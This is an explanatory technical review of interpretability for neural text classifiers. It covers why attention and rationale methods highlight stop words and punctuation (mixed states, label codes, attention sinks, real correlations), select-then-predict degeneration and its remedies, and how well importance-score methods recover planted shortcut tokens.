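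Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tested how much context each token stores in *LLM-Microscope* by training a network to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's vectors. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and nouns were among the tokens it worked worst from. A highlighted "the" can therefore represent information about the preceding text as well as the word itself.

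### The pattern of weights can encode the label

An attention layer can process the whole text before it sets the weights, so the pattern of weights can carry information by itself. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of a model that always highlights the first word of a positive review and the last word of a negative one. Later layers can then recover the label from the position of the weight, whatever the two words are. Bai and colleagues call this a *combinatorial shortcut*.

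To see whether networks learn such codes, they added the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" to every IMDB review. The attention layer could give weight only to these four tokens and to the first five tokens of the review, but it could use the whole review to choose the weights. Since every review contained the added tokens, their presence revealed nothing about the label. This is how a model that simply added up the weighted vectors divided its attention on the training reviews, averaged over ten runs:

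| Label | "A" | "B" | "C" | "D" | All four added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 68.3% |
| Negative | 0.1% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 18.5% | 93.5% |

For a typical positive review, about two-thirds of the weight in the sum is on the vector for "A". For a negative one, nearly all of it is on the vectors for "B", "C" and "D". The final layer only has to tell these two mixtures apart. Bai and colleagues think the same code kept appearing because, in the fixed word vectors they used, "A" is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the other three are closer to "bad".

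The weight on "A" helps produce the answer, so moving it elsewhere could change the prediction. But the model put the weight there because of other words in the review, and the highlighting doesn't show which ones.

This experiment strongly favored learning a code because the first five words of a review rarely show whether it is positive or negative, whereas an ordinary classifier can put its weight directly on "rude" or "delicious". The result also depended on the layers after the attention layer. With a more complex network that takes word order into account, the added tokens got 17.0% of the attention in positive reviews but 85.2% in negative ones.

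Codes also seem to appear in a more realistic setting. The L2X method trains a second network, the selector, to choose a few words that explain a classifier's prediction. Bai and colleagues used it to choose ten words from each IMDB review. When they also gave the selector the prediction it had to explain, it tended to choose frequent words such as "and". Given only the chosen words, the original classifier reproduced its original prediction 48.8% of the time, down from 89.2% when the selector had not received the prediction. The likely reason is that L2X trains the selector together with another network that learns to decode its choices, while the original classifier never learned the code.

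Bai and colleagues propose two fixes meant to stop later layers from learning a code. *Random attention pretraining* first trains the later layers with random attention weights, which carry no information about the label, then freezes those layers and trains only the attention layer.

The other repair, *mask-neutral learning*, trains all the layers but multiplies each example's loss by

w = P(y) / P(y | m)

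where y is the label and m is the pattern of weights. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but 90% of those with most of their weight on "A" are positive. A positive review with this pattern then counts 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times, and a negative one counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times. Nine such positive reviews have the same total influence as one negative review, so the pattern no longer predicts the label.

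In the model that added up the vectors, random pretraining reduced the added tokens' share of attention to 6.9% for positive reviews and 20.6% for negative ones. Mask-neutral learning reduced it to 6.5% and 6.7%. In the more complex network, mask-neutral learning left the shares at 20.5% and 20.8%. The positive share was slightly higher than before, but the two shares were now nearly equal, and a code depends on a difference between the labels. The two repairs also raised L2X's score from 48.8% to 97.1% and 94.3%.

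Neither fix is certain to work. Random pretraining is inefficient when there are many possible patterns and most are useless. On images of handwritten digits, it reduced L2X's score from 94.9% to 66.3%. Mask-neutral learning depends on a good estimate of P(y | m), and P(y | m) keeps changing as the attention layer learns.

The possibility that attention weights encode the prediction also complicates one of Wiegreffe and Pinter's arguments for attention. They took the weights from a trained LSTM and used them in a network that processes each word separately. On IMDB, this network had an F1 score of 90.5 with the LSTM's weights, 88.8 when it learned its own, and 86.3 with equal weights. On the diabetes records, the corresponding scores were 75.3, 69.9 and 40.4. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights contain some measure of each word's importance. That may well be true, but the LSTM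 computed the weights from the whole text, so their pattern could also have conveyed part of its prediction.

### Attention sinks

A transformer layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. Softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. In that case, the head can put most of the weight on a token whose vector is so short that it adds little to the output. Tokens that receive a lot of attention despite having little relevant content are called *attention sinks*.

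*What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reported that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the marker that separates two pieces of text. Some attention heads focused on full stops and commas. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for attention to the marker were very small, which suggests that changing this attention would hardly affect BERT's output. The paper proposed that heads attend to these tokens when their usual function doesn't apply.

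Each attention head outputs a weighted sum of *value vectors*, which are transformed versions of the vectors at each position. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore measured a token's contribution by multiplying its weight by the length of its value vector. Separators, full stops and commas in BERT had large weights but generally made small contributions.

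Common words also tended to have short value vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT apparently limits the influence of stop words by giving them short vectors, and a display of attention weights does not show vector length. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) reached a similar conclusion about separators and punctuation by ignoring the part of the attention weights that cannot affect a layer's output.

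In many newer language models, the main sink is the first token. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, studied five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. They describe the sink's value vector as 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head, but the median ratios they report range from 0.05 to 0.30, so it may be up to 20 times shorter.

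Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found the same pattern in diffusion language models, which fill in many missing words at once. The average length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in one model, and 3.15 and 7.79 in another. The sinks in these models change position as the model generates text.

An attention sink may get its attention regardless of which word is there. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that tokens in the second half of a text gave 56.3% of their attention to the first position, on average across most layers. The figure was still 56.1% when they set the first token's word vector to zero, but it fell to 1.7% when they replaced the signal that marks the first position with the one for the second. If a review starts with "The", GPT-2's attention weights will probably highlight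 "The", but they would highlight almost any other word there too.

Sinks still affect a model's output. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured contributions using the direction of each value vector as well as its length:

contribution = α × (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(v, o)

Here v is the token's value vector and o is the output. The contributions sum to 1, and a negative contribution means the token opposes the output. Cunningham and Cirone found that in Llama-3.1-8B the first token's vector tends to point slightly away from the others, with a cosine of about −0.2.

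For example, suppose a head gives 0.8 of its weight to a sink with a vector of length 1 and 0.2 to a word with a vector of length 6, and the cosine between the vectors is −0.2. The sink has 80% of the weight but accounts for 40% of the total if we multiply each weight by the vector's length, and about 26% if we also consider direction.

When Cunningham and Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero, the model got steadily worse at predicting text. This shouldn't happen if this attention sink only absorbs unneeded weight. They think its value vector cancels out the combined effect of many small weights on irrelevant tokens.

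Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, removed attention heads one at a time from a model that processes video, audio and text. Two heads had similar sink scores (0.76 and 0.78), but on one test of whether sounds lead the model to report things that aren't in a video, removing the first improved performance by 0.88% and removing the second worsened it by 3.43%. Yoo and colleagues describe the sink's value vector as a shared bias that a head adds to its output at every position. Such a bias can affect the model's performance without being a reason to classify a particular review as positive.

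A punctuation mark can be a sink and also store a summary. *SepSeq* (2026) describes separators that attract a lot of attention and whose vectors often contain key information about the preceding segment. *SepLLM* (2024) uses this by training models in which each token can attend only to nearby tokens, the first few tokens and separators, so the model has to compress earlier segments into their separators. A comma with a short value vector may therefore still be important. Kobayashi and colleagues' results are averages over many heads, and a few heads that retrieve a summary from a comma could be enough to determine the label.

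### When the stop word really predicts the label

The likelihood-ratio scores described earlier show that stop words can carry information about the label. A model may therefore attend to "the" or "my" because it has learned this correlation, in which case the highlighting is faithful.

There is little direct evidence that attention lands on a stop word because the prediction depends on it. The closest case is Jain and Wallace's experiment with diabetes records. When their model had predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights often changed the output a lot. They suspect that a few tokens are very reliable signs of diabetes and that the prediction changes sharply when those tokens lose their weight. The tokens may well be legitimate medical terms, so the experiment shows only that attention can land on words the prediction depends on.

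Punctuation in Yelp reviews could be a real example. Mohankumar and colleagues counted all punctuation marks together, and exclamation marks may well be more common in reviews with one of the two labels. Liusie and colleagues found that a network without pretraining picked up the stop-word pattern in IMDB reviews, which makes it more plausible that an LSTM would learn something similar.

A correlation the model relies on can also be hard to see in the attention weights. An LSTM that relies on exclamation marks can carry information about them forward to later positions, so the largest weight might fall on an unrelated word in the next sentence.

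### Telling the four causes apart

Four tests can help to identify the cause of a large weight on a stop word or punctuation mark:

1. Shuffle the weights while keeping the vectors fixed. Jain and Wallace did this 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output.
2. Multiply each weight by the length of its vector and, if possible, take direction into account too.
3. Delete every copy of the word from the text and run the model again.
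4. Test the model on data where the word is equally common with every label, or where its link with the label is reversed.

None of the studies above ran all four tests on one model, so the results below are predictions that assume only one cause is present.

| Cause | Shuffle the weights | Scale by vector length | Delete the word | Break the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed states | Output barely changes | Share stays large | Output barely changes | Accuracy holds |
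| Code in the weights | Output changes | Share usually stays large | Weight moves, and output may change | Accuracy holds |
| Attention sink | Output often changes | Share falls sharply | Another token may become the sink | Accuracy holds |
| Real correlation | Output changes | Share usually stays large | Output moves away from the associated label | Accuracy falls |

Shuffling the attention weights can greatly change the output of a head with a sink because it moves most of the weight to tokens with longer vectors. In the example with a sink and one other word, swapping the two weights increases the length of the head's output from about 1.3 to 4.8. A large change therefore doesn't prove that the highlighted word was important.

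If shuffling the attention weights barely changes the prediction, that doesn't prove that the model ignores a word. Shuffling tests whether it matters where the attention layer puts its weight, but a full stop can also influence the prediction through the hidden states of other words. Deleting the full stop removes both kinds of influence.

Deletion can itself disrupt a transformer. When Razzhigaev and colleagues removed stop words from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 36.5%. It still fell to 40.3% when they had GPT-4o remove only the stop words and punctuation it classified as unnecessary for the meaning. The model may have lost places where it stores context, or the shortened text may have been unfamiliar. Replacing a full stop with a semicolon is a less disruptive test because it leaves a separator in place.

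One can also check for a code by training a small classifier to predict the label from the weights alone. Success may suggest a code if the highlighted token is equally common with every label, as "A" was in the experiment by Bai and colleagues. It isn't conclusive, because opinion words may tend to appear in different places in positive and negative reviews. Retraining the model with one of the two repairs would show whether the pattern depends on a code.

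For the Yelp classifier, the high conicity and the results of the diversity LSTM suggest that attention landed on punctuation because the hidden states mixed information from several words. But Mohankumar and colleagues did not delete the punctuation or test the model on reviews where punctuation was unrelated to the label, so the classifier may also have relied on exclamation marks.

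## Models that select a passage first and then predict from it

In *select-then-predict* models, like the one that read the beer review, the predictor sees only the words that the selector picks. A classifier with an attention layer, by contrast, can put most of its attention weight on a full stop and still use every other word in the review. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) proposed the standard select-then-predict design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* and tested it on predicting the rating for one aspect of a beer from its review.

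For each word, the selector outputs a probability, and a random draw turns it into z_t = 1 (keep the word) or z_t = 0 (drop it). The predictor estimates the rating from the words that remain. Nobody tells the model which words to keep. Both networks learn by minimising a single cost:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The squared error penalizes inaccurate predictions. The λ₁ term adds a penalty for each selected word, and the λ₂ term adds one each time the selection starts or stops, which favours phrases over scattered words.

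With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, both within the range that Lei and colleagues used, the total penalty is 0.0042 for selecting ten consecutive words from the middle of a review and 0.015 for ten scattered words. For a single full stop it is 0.0015, which is about as low as the penalty for a selection can get. For comparison, their predictor had an average squared error of 0.0087 when given the full text. The penalties keep rationales short and connected but do nothing to make them meaningful.

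The selector is hard to train because a review of 145 words, the average length in this dataset, has 2¹⁴⁵ possible selections. Training therefore estimates the gradient from a few sampled selections and makes those with lower loss more likely. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) points out that this estimate can vary a lot between samples because there are so many possible selections.

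The results were still good. Of the words selected to explain the appearance rating, 96.3% came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance. The figure was 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate, while for words chosen by attention weight the figures were 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. However, a full stop at the end of the right sentence would presumably count as correct on this measure. Lei and colleagues also trained on reviews in which the ratings for different aspects were less correlated than usual, because they expected the normal correlation to confuse the model.

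### What the guarantee covers

Many researchers call the selected words a faithful explanation because the predictor can't use the dropped words, so by that standard the lone full stop in the beer review was a faithful rationale.

But the selector reads the whole review before it chooses, so a dropped word can still affect the answer by changing which words the selector keeps. The guarantee therefore applies only to the predictor, not the whole model. If the selector kept the full stop because it had treated "murky, semi-opaque honey" as praise, editing that phrase could change the prediction even though the phrase is not highlighted. The full stop would correctly show what the predictor used, but it would mislead readers about why the model gave its answer.

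### How the two halves agree on a code

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls this failure *degeneration*. In one of its examples, the selector highlights "." in positive reviews and "," in negative ones, and the predictor learns to infer the label from the punctuation mark. The attention codes in the previous section work similarly.

Suppose there are 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and every review contains both marks. The presence of a full stop then reveals nothing:

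P(positive | review contains ".") = 0.5

Now suppose the selector judges 90% of the reviews in each class correctly, and picks a full stop if it thinks the review is positive and a comma otherwise. It picks a full stop in 450 positive reviews and 50 negative ones, so

P(positive | selector picks ".") = 450 / 500 = 0.9

The label is independent of the mark in the data, but the two become dependent once the selector's choice is given. Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier researchers overlooked this difference and treated the selected passages and their labels as if they reflected only how the two are related in the data, when they also depend on the selector.

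A code can develop by accident. Early in training, the selector might pick a full stop in 52% of positive reviews and 48% of negative ones. The predictor then learns to assign a slightly higher probability to "positive" when it sees a full stop. The selector can now reduce the loss by picking full stops more often in positive reviews, which raises that probability further. The same feedback can also reinforce the selection of opinion words, which start with a much stronger link to the label, so a code is not inevitable.

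The length penalty encourages the selector to use a code. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that if the input determines the label without noise, a selector can transmit the label by selecting at most one feature, as long as there are at least as many features as classes. If the penalty rises with every selected feature, training favors this code over a longer selection that is equally accurate.

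Unlike a shortcut in the dataset, a code made by the selector may keep working on new data. If the selector identifies opinions well, the predictor will also make good predictions from the full stop on text from another website. Testing on out-of-distribution data is one of the best ways to expose a dataset shortcut, but it could easily miss a code.

### Signs of codes in trained models

The selector needs the label, or a good prediction of it, before it can encode the label in its selection. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a separate classifier predicted the label from the full review and passed that prediction to the selector, which then chose about 10% of the words. Precision here is the share of selected words that people had also marked as relevant.

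| Model | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Selector also receives the predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| The same, with a complement predictor | 86.2% | 85.7% |

Accuracy rose to nearly 87.6%, the accuracy of a classifier given the full text, while precision fell by about 18 points. One would expect this if the selector had started to transmit the label through irrelevant words.

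The paper's remedy is the *complement predictor* in the last row, a third network that learns to predict the label from the dropped words, while the selector learns to make that difficult. If the selector sends only a full stop, the complement predictor can use all the opinion words.

On a harder set of reviews, containing only the sentences about appearance, a classifier predicted the label from the dropped words with 85.8% accuracy when the selector had received the predicted label, compared with 83.1% when words were dropped at random. That selector was therefore worse than chance at finding the useful words. Training with the complement predictor reduced the accuracy from the dropped words to 73.6%.

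In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) looked for codes in another way, by training a classifier to guess a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On IMDB film reviews, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design, where chance would give 50%. It was right 54.2% of the time for FRESH, the method proposed in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. FRESH trains the selector and the predictor separately, so they have less opportunity to adapt to each other.

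Counts of punctuation marks and capital letters, together with the length of the selected passage, also predicted the decision 57.8% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design on IMDB, compared with 51.2% for the same counts taken from full reviews. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this doesn't prove the predictor used such signals. Positive and negative opinions may simply tend to appear in different places.

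In a 2023 experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the selector an initial tendency to encode the label in its choice of words, then trained the model as usual. They used reviews in which the ratings for different aspects were only weakly correlated, to reduce the effect of shortcuts in the data. As they strengthened the initial tendency, the accuracy of the standard design rose from 83.9% to 87.6%, while the overlap between the selected words and human highlights fell from an F1 of 42.7 to 8.8. F1 combines the share of selected words that people highlighted with the share of highlighted words that the model selected. Training evidently does not remove a code that already works. The experiment can't show how often such codes arise without this initial tendency.

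### High accuracy on random fragments

In the 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues removed accuracy from the selector's objective, so that it learned only to pick about 10% of each review, more or less at random. A predictor trained on these fragments to judge the beer's aroma reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews scored about 58% on the same fragments. The researchers conclude that the fragments contained little real evidence and that the first predictor had learned to treat trivial patterns as signs of the label.

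This result is weaker evidence for codes than it seems. The selector's training no longer rewarded accuracy, so it did not favor encoding the label. The predictor also did much worse on validation reviews, which it had not trained on, so part of the effect is overfitting. The 58% may also understate how much evidence the fragments held, because it came from a predictor trained only on full reviews. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a classifier trained on a random tenth of each beer review scored 65.7% when judging appearance.

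The selector learns from the predictor's accuracy on the training data. The experiment does support the narrower point that this accuracy carries very little information about which words matter if a predictor can reach 95% on almost any fragment.

### Training against an attacker

Liu and colleagues' repair adds a second network, called an attacker, trained to select words from a review that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can fool it by selecting a full stop from a negative review. But if the predictor relies on real praise, a negative review that contains no praise gives the attacker nothing suitable to select.

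The predictor then learns to give each label a probability of 50% when it sees the attacker's selections. Training alternates between the attacker and the other two networks. On beer reviews, the attacker changed the predictor's answer very often without this correction but only about half the time with it, which is what random answers would produce.

An obvious objection is that many negative reviews do contain some praise. The attacker could find it, and the predictor would then learn to ignore real evidence. Liu and colleagues reply with a calculation. Let *a* be the share of positive reviews from which the selector picks a piece of praise, and *b* the share of negative reviews from which the attacker picks the same thing. The predictor's confidence that this praise means "positive" settles at

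1 − b / (2(a + b))

If the praise is four times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, the predictor's confidence is 0.9. Even if the praise is equally common in both, the confidence is 0.75, so the predictor still gives the right label.

The same formula shows that the correction makes a code less effective than genuine praise but doesn't rule one out. Nearly every review contains a full stop, so *a* and *b* can both be close to 1, and the predictor could still treat the full stop as a positive sign with a confidence of 0.75. Even so, the attacker's success rate of about 50% suggests that the codes mostly disappeared in practice.

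The clearest improvement was on hotel reviews, where the task was to judge the service. The standard design was 97.5% accurate, but the passages it selected overlapped with human highlights at an F1 of 33.5. Training against the attacker raised the F1 to 47.1, with an accuracy of 97.0%. The annotated test set has 200 reviews, so if the accuracy figures come from that set, they differ by one review.

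Overlap also improved in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. Liu and colleagues ran every text experiment with a single random seed, but they argue that luck is unlikely to explain gains across so many datasets and settings. Their argument is reasonable for the overall direction of the results, but the size of any one gain is uncertain, and the smallest could easily be noise.

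A low overlap score also doesn't mean that a model is selecting punctuation. People highlighted about 11.5% of the words in the hotel reviews, so a random selection would have about that precision. The standard design's precision was 34.2%. Some of the words it selected that people hadn't highlighted may have been praise or criticism of something other than the service. The scores don't show how often a model selects a lone full stop, as happened in the cherry-picked beer review.

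### When the correlation is already in the data

A selector may also pick a full stop because full stops actually predict the label in the training data. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) created this situation on purpose in *Invariant Rationalization*. They split the IMDB training reviews into two halves and put a comma or a full stop at the start of each review. Commas went with positive labels and full stops with negative ones 90% of the time in one half and 70% in the other, but only 10% or 30% of the time in the test data.

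The standard design included the planted mark in its rationale for 78.2% of test reviews, and its test accuracy was 72.3%. These rationales were probably faithful, because the marks were useful for prediction during training.

The complement predictor is a remedy for codes, but it can strengthen a shortcut that comes from the data, such as the planted mark. If the selector left the mark out, the complement predictor could predict the label from it, so the selector has to include it. Chang and colleagues excluded this method from the comparison because it would obviously fail.

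Their own remedy relies on the planted link differing between the two halves, which they call *environments*. One predictor sees only the selected words, while another also knows which half the review came from. A prediction based on a comma is right 90% of the time in one half and 70% in the other, so knowing the half helps. Words that express the reviewer's opinion should mean the same in both halves. Training therefore penalizes the selector whenever the better-informed predictor does better. Trained this way, the model never selected the planted marks, and its test accuracy was 87.1%.

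Real environments can differ in subtler ways. Chang and colleagues suggest using beer brands as environments. In their example, 50% of the beers smell good in one environment and 60% in the other. A remark about smell predicts the smell rating correctly 90% of the time in both. A favourable overall remark predicts it correctly 90% of the time in the first environment and 92.6% in the second. Even this small difference is enough, in principle, to distinguish the two kinds of remark.

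On beer reviews with strongly correlated ratings, the method raised the overlap for appearance from 12.3 to 53.5 when each model selected 20 words, and accuracy rose from 77.7% to 81.3%. The standard design's precision was 13.5% on this task, compared with the 96.3% that Lei and colleagues reported on less correlated data. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the amount of training data, but the comparison suggests how much the original result depended on removing the correlation first.

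Liu and colleagues object in their 2023 paper that this approach requires finding environments in which the spurious link changes. Any spurious feature whose link stays the same across environments will pass the test. A code would probably pass too, because if the selector detects the reviewer's opinion and signals it by selecting a full stop, the full stop is as reliable as the opinion in every environment.

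### Selecting everything that determines the label

The 2023 paper proposes a criterion meant to deal with both problems. It relies on *d-separation*, a rule for working out from a causal diagram which variables become independent once others are known. The smell label depends directly on the remarks about smell and, as in the earlier example of beer brands, remarks about taste add nothing once those are known. A good selection should therefore satisfy

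P(label | selection) = P(label | whole review)

Liu and colleagues prove that the dropped words are d-separated from the label exactly when the selection contains all of the label's direct causes. Selecting the entire review would also meet this condition, so the length penalty is still necessary.

The proof assumes that the label has no effect on the text. This is questionable for reviews, since someone may decide on a score and then write the review to justify it. In Chang and colleagues' diagram of the same beer data, the smell score partly determines the reviewer's overall remarks, which violates the assumption.

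To apply the criterion, Liu and colleagues train the predictor on both full reviews and selections. They then train the selector to make the predictor's output on the selection match its output on the full review, without directly rewarding accuracy. On reviews with correlated ratings, with about 10% of the words selected, the overlap for appearance was 63.9, compared with 23.6 for the standard design and 36.2 for the method based on environments. On the hotel-service reviews, the overlap was 47.8 with an accuracy of 97.0%, almost the same as with the attacker.

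The method also did well when the selector started with a tendency to encode the label. Its overlap stayed between 61 and 63 at all three strengths of that tendency, while the standard design's fell sharply. The theory doesn't fully explain why. The predictor estimates P(label | selection) from the selector's own choices, so once the predictor has learned a code, it could give the same output for a full stop as for the full review. Training the same predictor on full reviews, where both marks appear regardless of the label, may make a code harder to learn.

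The standard design did worse with a more capable network. Its overlap on less correlated appearance reviews was 72.3 with a small recurrent network and 14.7 with BERT. The d-separation method scored 80.1 with the recurrent network and 87.1 with BERT. Liu and colleagues say they don't know why pretrained models do so poorly in this design, and they warn that results with these models are very sensitive to the training settings.

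### Does a sensible selection explain the decision?

Even a selection that looks reasonable may not explain the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It classifies this review as negative for that reason, but passes on only the word "disappointed", which it has learned will lead the predictor to the same answer. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction, but a reader who sees only "disappointed" will think the model merely misjudged the review because of that word.

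Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) make the same point with a constructed model in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. An ordinary classifier reads the whole text and decides on a label. A selector then picks the three most positive or most negative words, depending on that label, and a predictor predicts the label from those words. The highlighting looks excellent, but the decision was made inside the unexplained classifier. They conclude that a select-then-predict model is interpretable only if people can understand how the selector chooses words.

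Liu and colleagues (2025) reply that degeneration, including the problem Zheng and colleagues describe, comes from treating the selector's biased sample as representative of the data. Their attacker corrects part of that bias. But it wouldn't expose the constructed model, because the three most positive words in a review are real evidence, and the attacker can't find similar words in a thoroughly negative review. Overlap with human highlights wouldn't expose the model either. Most of the evidence for these repairs therefore concerns plausibility.

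Liu and colleagues have a better defence, which is that they want the selected words to explain why a text has its label in the dataset, whatever model someone uses. By that standard, "disappointed" may be a good rationale even if the selector was reacting to "Iran", but it would still be a bad one for someone who wants to dispute this model's decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the confusion to readers' assumptions about highlighted words. Some readers assume the model selected the words as a summary before deciding, and others assume it selected them afterwards as evidence for its decision. The standard design guarantees neither. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that this kind of mismatch is a problem with the interpretation rather than the evidence, since highlighted words have no meaning until someone interprets them.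 In the case of the lone full stop, it is correct to say that the predictor received only that character, but not that the model liked the beer because of it.

Their alternative reverses the order. The model first predicts from the full text, then a selector looks for words that lead to the same prediction on their own, and a final step checks that they do. The selector can't influence the decision, and accuracy doesn't suffer. But a selection can pass the check without being meaningful, as the single word "did" would have in the question about Tesla's money. Jacovi and Goldberg recognise that many selections can pass, and they propose choosing words that explain why the model predicted one label rather than a particular alternative.

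Zheng and colleagues object that the check runs the model on texts with missing words, where its output may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg's version reduces this risk by including randomly masked texts in the training data. Zheng and colleagues also prefer the selection to come before the prediction, if people can understand the selector.

They tested how close existing selectors come to that by replacing single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". People judged that 91 of 100 such replacements left the sentiment the same, and that the same rationale was still adequate in all 91. Among replacements that didn't alter the prediction, 33.5% changed which words one model selected, and 22.6% did so in another. In the first model, which was also the more accurate, over 70% of the changes in selection affected words other than the one replaced.

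Graduate students who knew machine learning then saw ten examples of the model's choices and tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 out of 80 right, compared with about 40 expected from guessing. The test was hard because two phrases in a sentence can be equally good evidence, and a reader has little basis for predicting which one the selector will pick. It also could not detect a hidden decision like the one about "Iran", because Zheng and colleagues left out every replacement that changed the prediction. Editing only the dropped words and counting how often the prediction changes would test for such hidden decisions.

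## Whether importance scores reveal a learned shortcut

Most classifiers have no selector, so a developer who wants to know what a trained model relied on often computes an importance score for every word or pixel. These scores can expose a shortcut only if the method gives the shortcut a high score and the developer realises that the highlighted word or patch is irrelevant to the task.

### How the methods produce their scores

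The gradient for a word is a list of numbers, one for each number in the word's embedding, so every gradient method needs a rule for turning the list into one score. One rule is the *L2 norm*, the square root of the sum of the squares. Another is the average. A third is *gradient × input*, the approximation from the first section. These rules can give very different scores. For a gradient of (3, −4, 1), the L2 norm is about 5.1, but the average is 0 because the positive and negative numbers cancel.

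A gradient can also be zero for a token that determines the answer. Suppose a model outputs the number of exclamation marks in a review, capped at 1, and each mark's presence can vary smoothly between 0 and 1. In a review with two marks, the total is 2, so slightly changing either mark leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are zero.

*Integrated Gradients* deals with this by averaging. It starts from a baseline input that is meant to contain no information, moves towards the real input in small steps, and calculates the gradient at each step:

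score = (input − baseline) × average gradient along the path

If the baseline has no exclamation marks, both marks grow from 0 to 1 together. For the first half of the path, the total is below the cap and each mark has a gradient of 1, and for the second half the gradient is 0. The gradient averages 0.5 over the path, so each mark scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the model's output of 1.

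LIME doesn't need gradients. Ribeiro and colleagues designed it to hide random parts of the input, run the model on each altered copy, and fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which parts are present. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and the formula's coefficients are the importance scores. For images, the scores depend on what replaces the hidden parts. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that filling a patch of snow with its average colour produces an off-white patch that still looks like snow. The model's output may then hardly change, even if the model relies on snow.

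SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the words to an empty input one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages over every possible order. In the example, whichever exclamation mark comes first gets all the credit, so each mark again scores 0.5. A long text has too many orders to try, so SHAP estimates the average.

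### Planting a shortcut and checking its rank

These methods can disagree completely about the same prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows the scores for a film-review sentence that BERT classified. The gradient's L2 norm gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient × input gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the model linked famous names to the label couldn't tell from these scores whether it did.

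Bastings and colleagues therefore trained models whose shortcut they knew. They invented new tokens, inserted them at random positions into copies of real training examples, and set the labels of those copies by one of three rules:

- Single token: one invented token makes the label positive and another makes it negative.
- Token in context: the same tokens determine the label only if a third invented token is also present.
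- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the label depends on which comes first.

Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a blog post also called *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, illustrate the ordered pair with the sentence "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which gets a negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea". With "zeroa" alone, the sentence keeps its positive label.

The altered copies made each training set 20% larger. Bastings and colleagues checked that the models had learned the rules by testing them on texts whose labels depended only on the invented tokens. Every model scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. On ordinary test data, the planted rules reduced accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average, so a normal test would not have revealed them.

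The researchers then measured precision, the share of the top-ranked words that were planted tokens. They checked the top word for the single-token rule and the top two for the others. With two words, a precision of 0.5 usually means the method found one token and missed its partner. The table gives the results for short film-review sentences from SST. Integrated Gradients used a masking or unknown-word token as its baseline, and LIME used 3,000 altered copies.

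| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

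The L2 norm was nearly perfect for BERT but typically found only one token of a pair for the LSTM. Gradient × input worked well for the LSTM but poorly for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which let signals skip layers, make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this. LIME was the most consistent of the four methods.

A method that reliably found one invented token could still fail to find two, especially in long texts. On full IMDB reviews, which are about ten times longer, gradient × input always found the LSTM's single token, but its precision was only 0.35 for the token in context. Precision can also make a method look better than it is. On a set of online comments, the L2 norm had a precision of 0.54 for the LSTM's token in context, yet a reader would have had to go an average of 26 words down the ranking to find both tokens.

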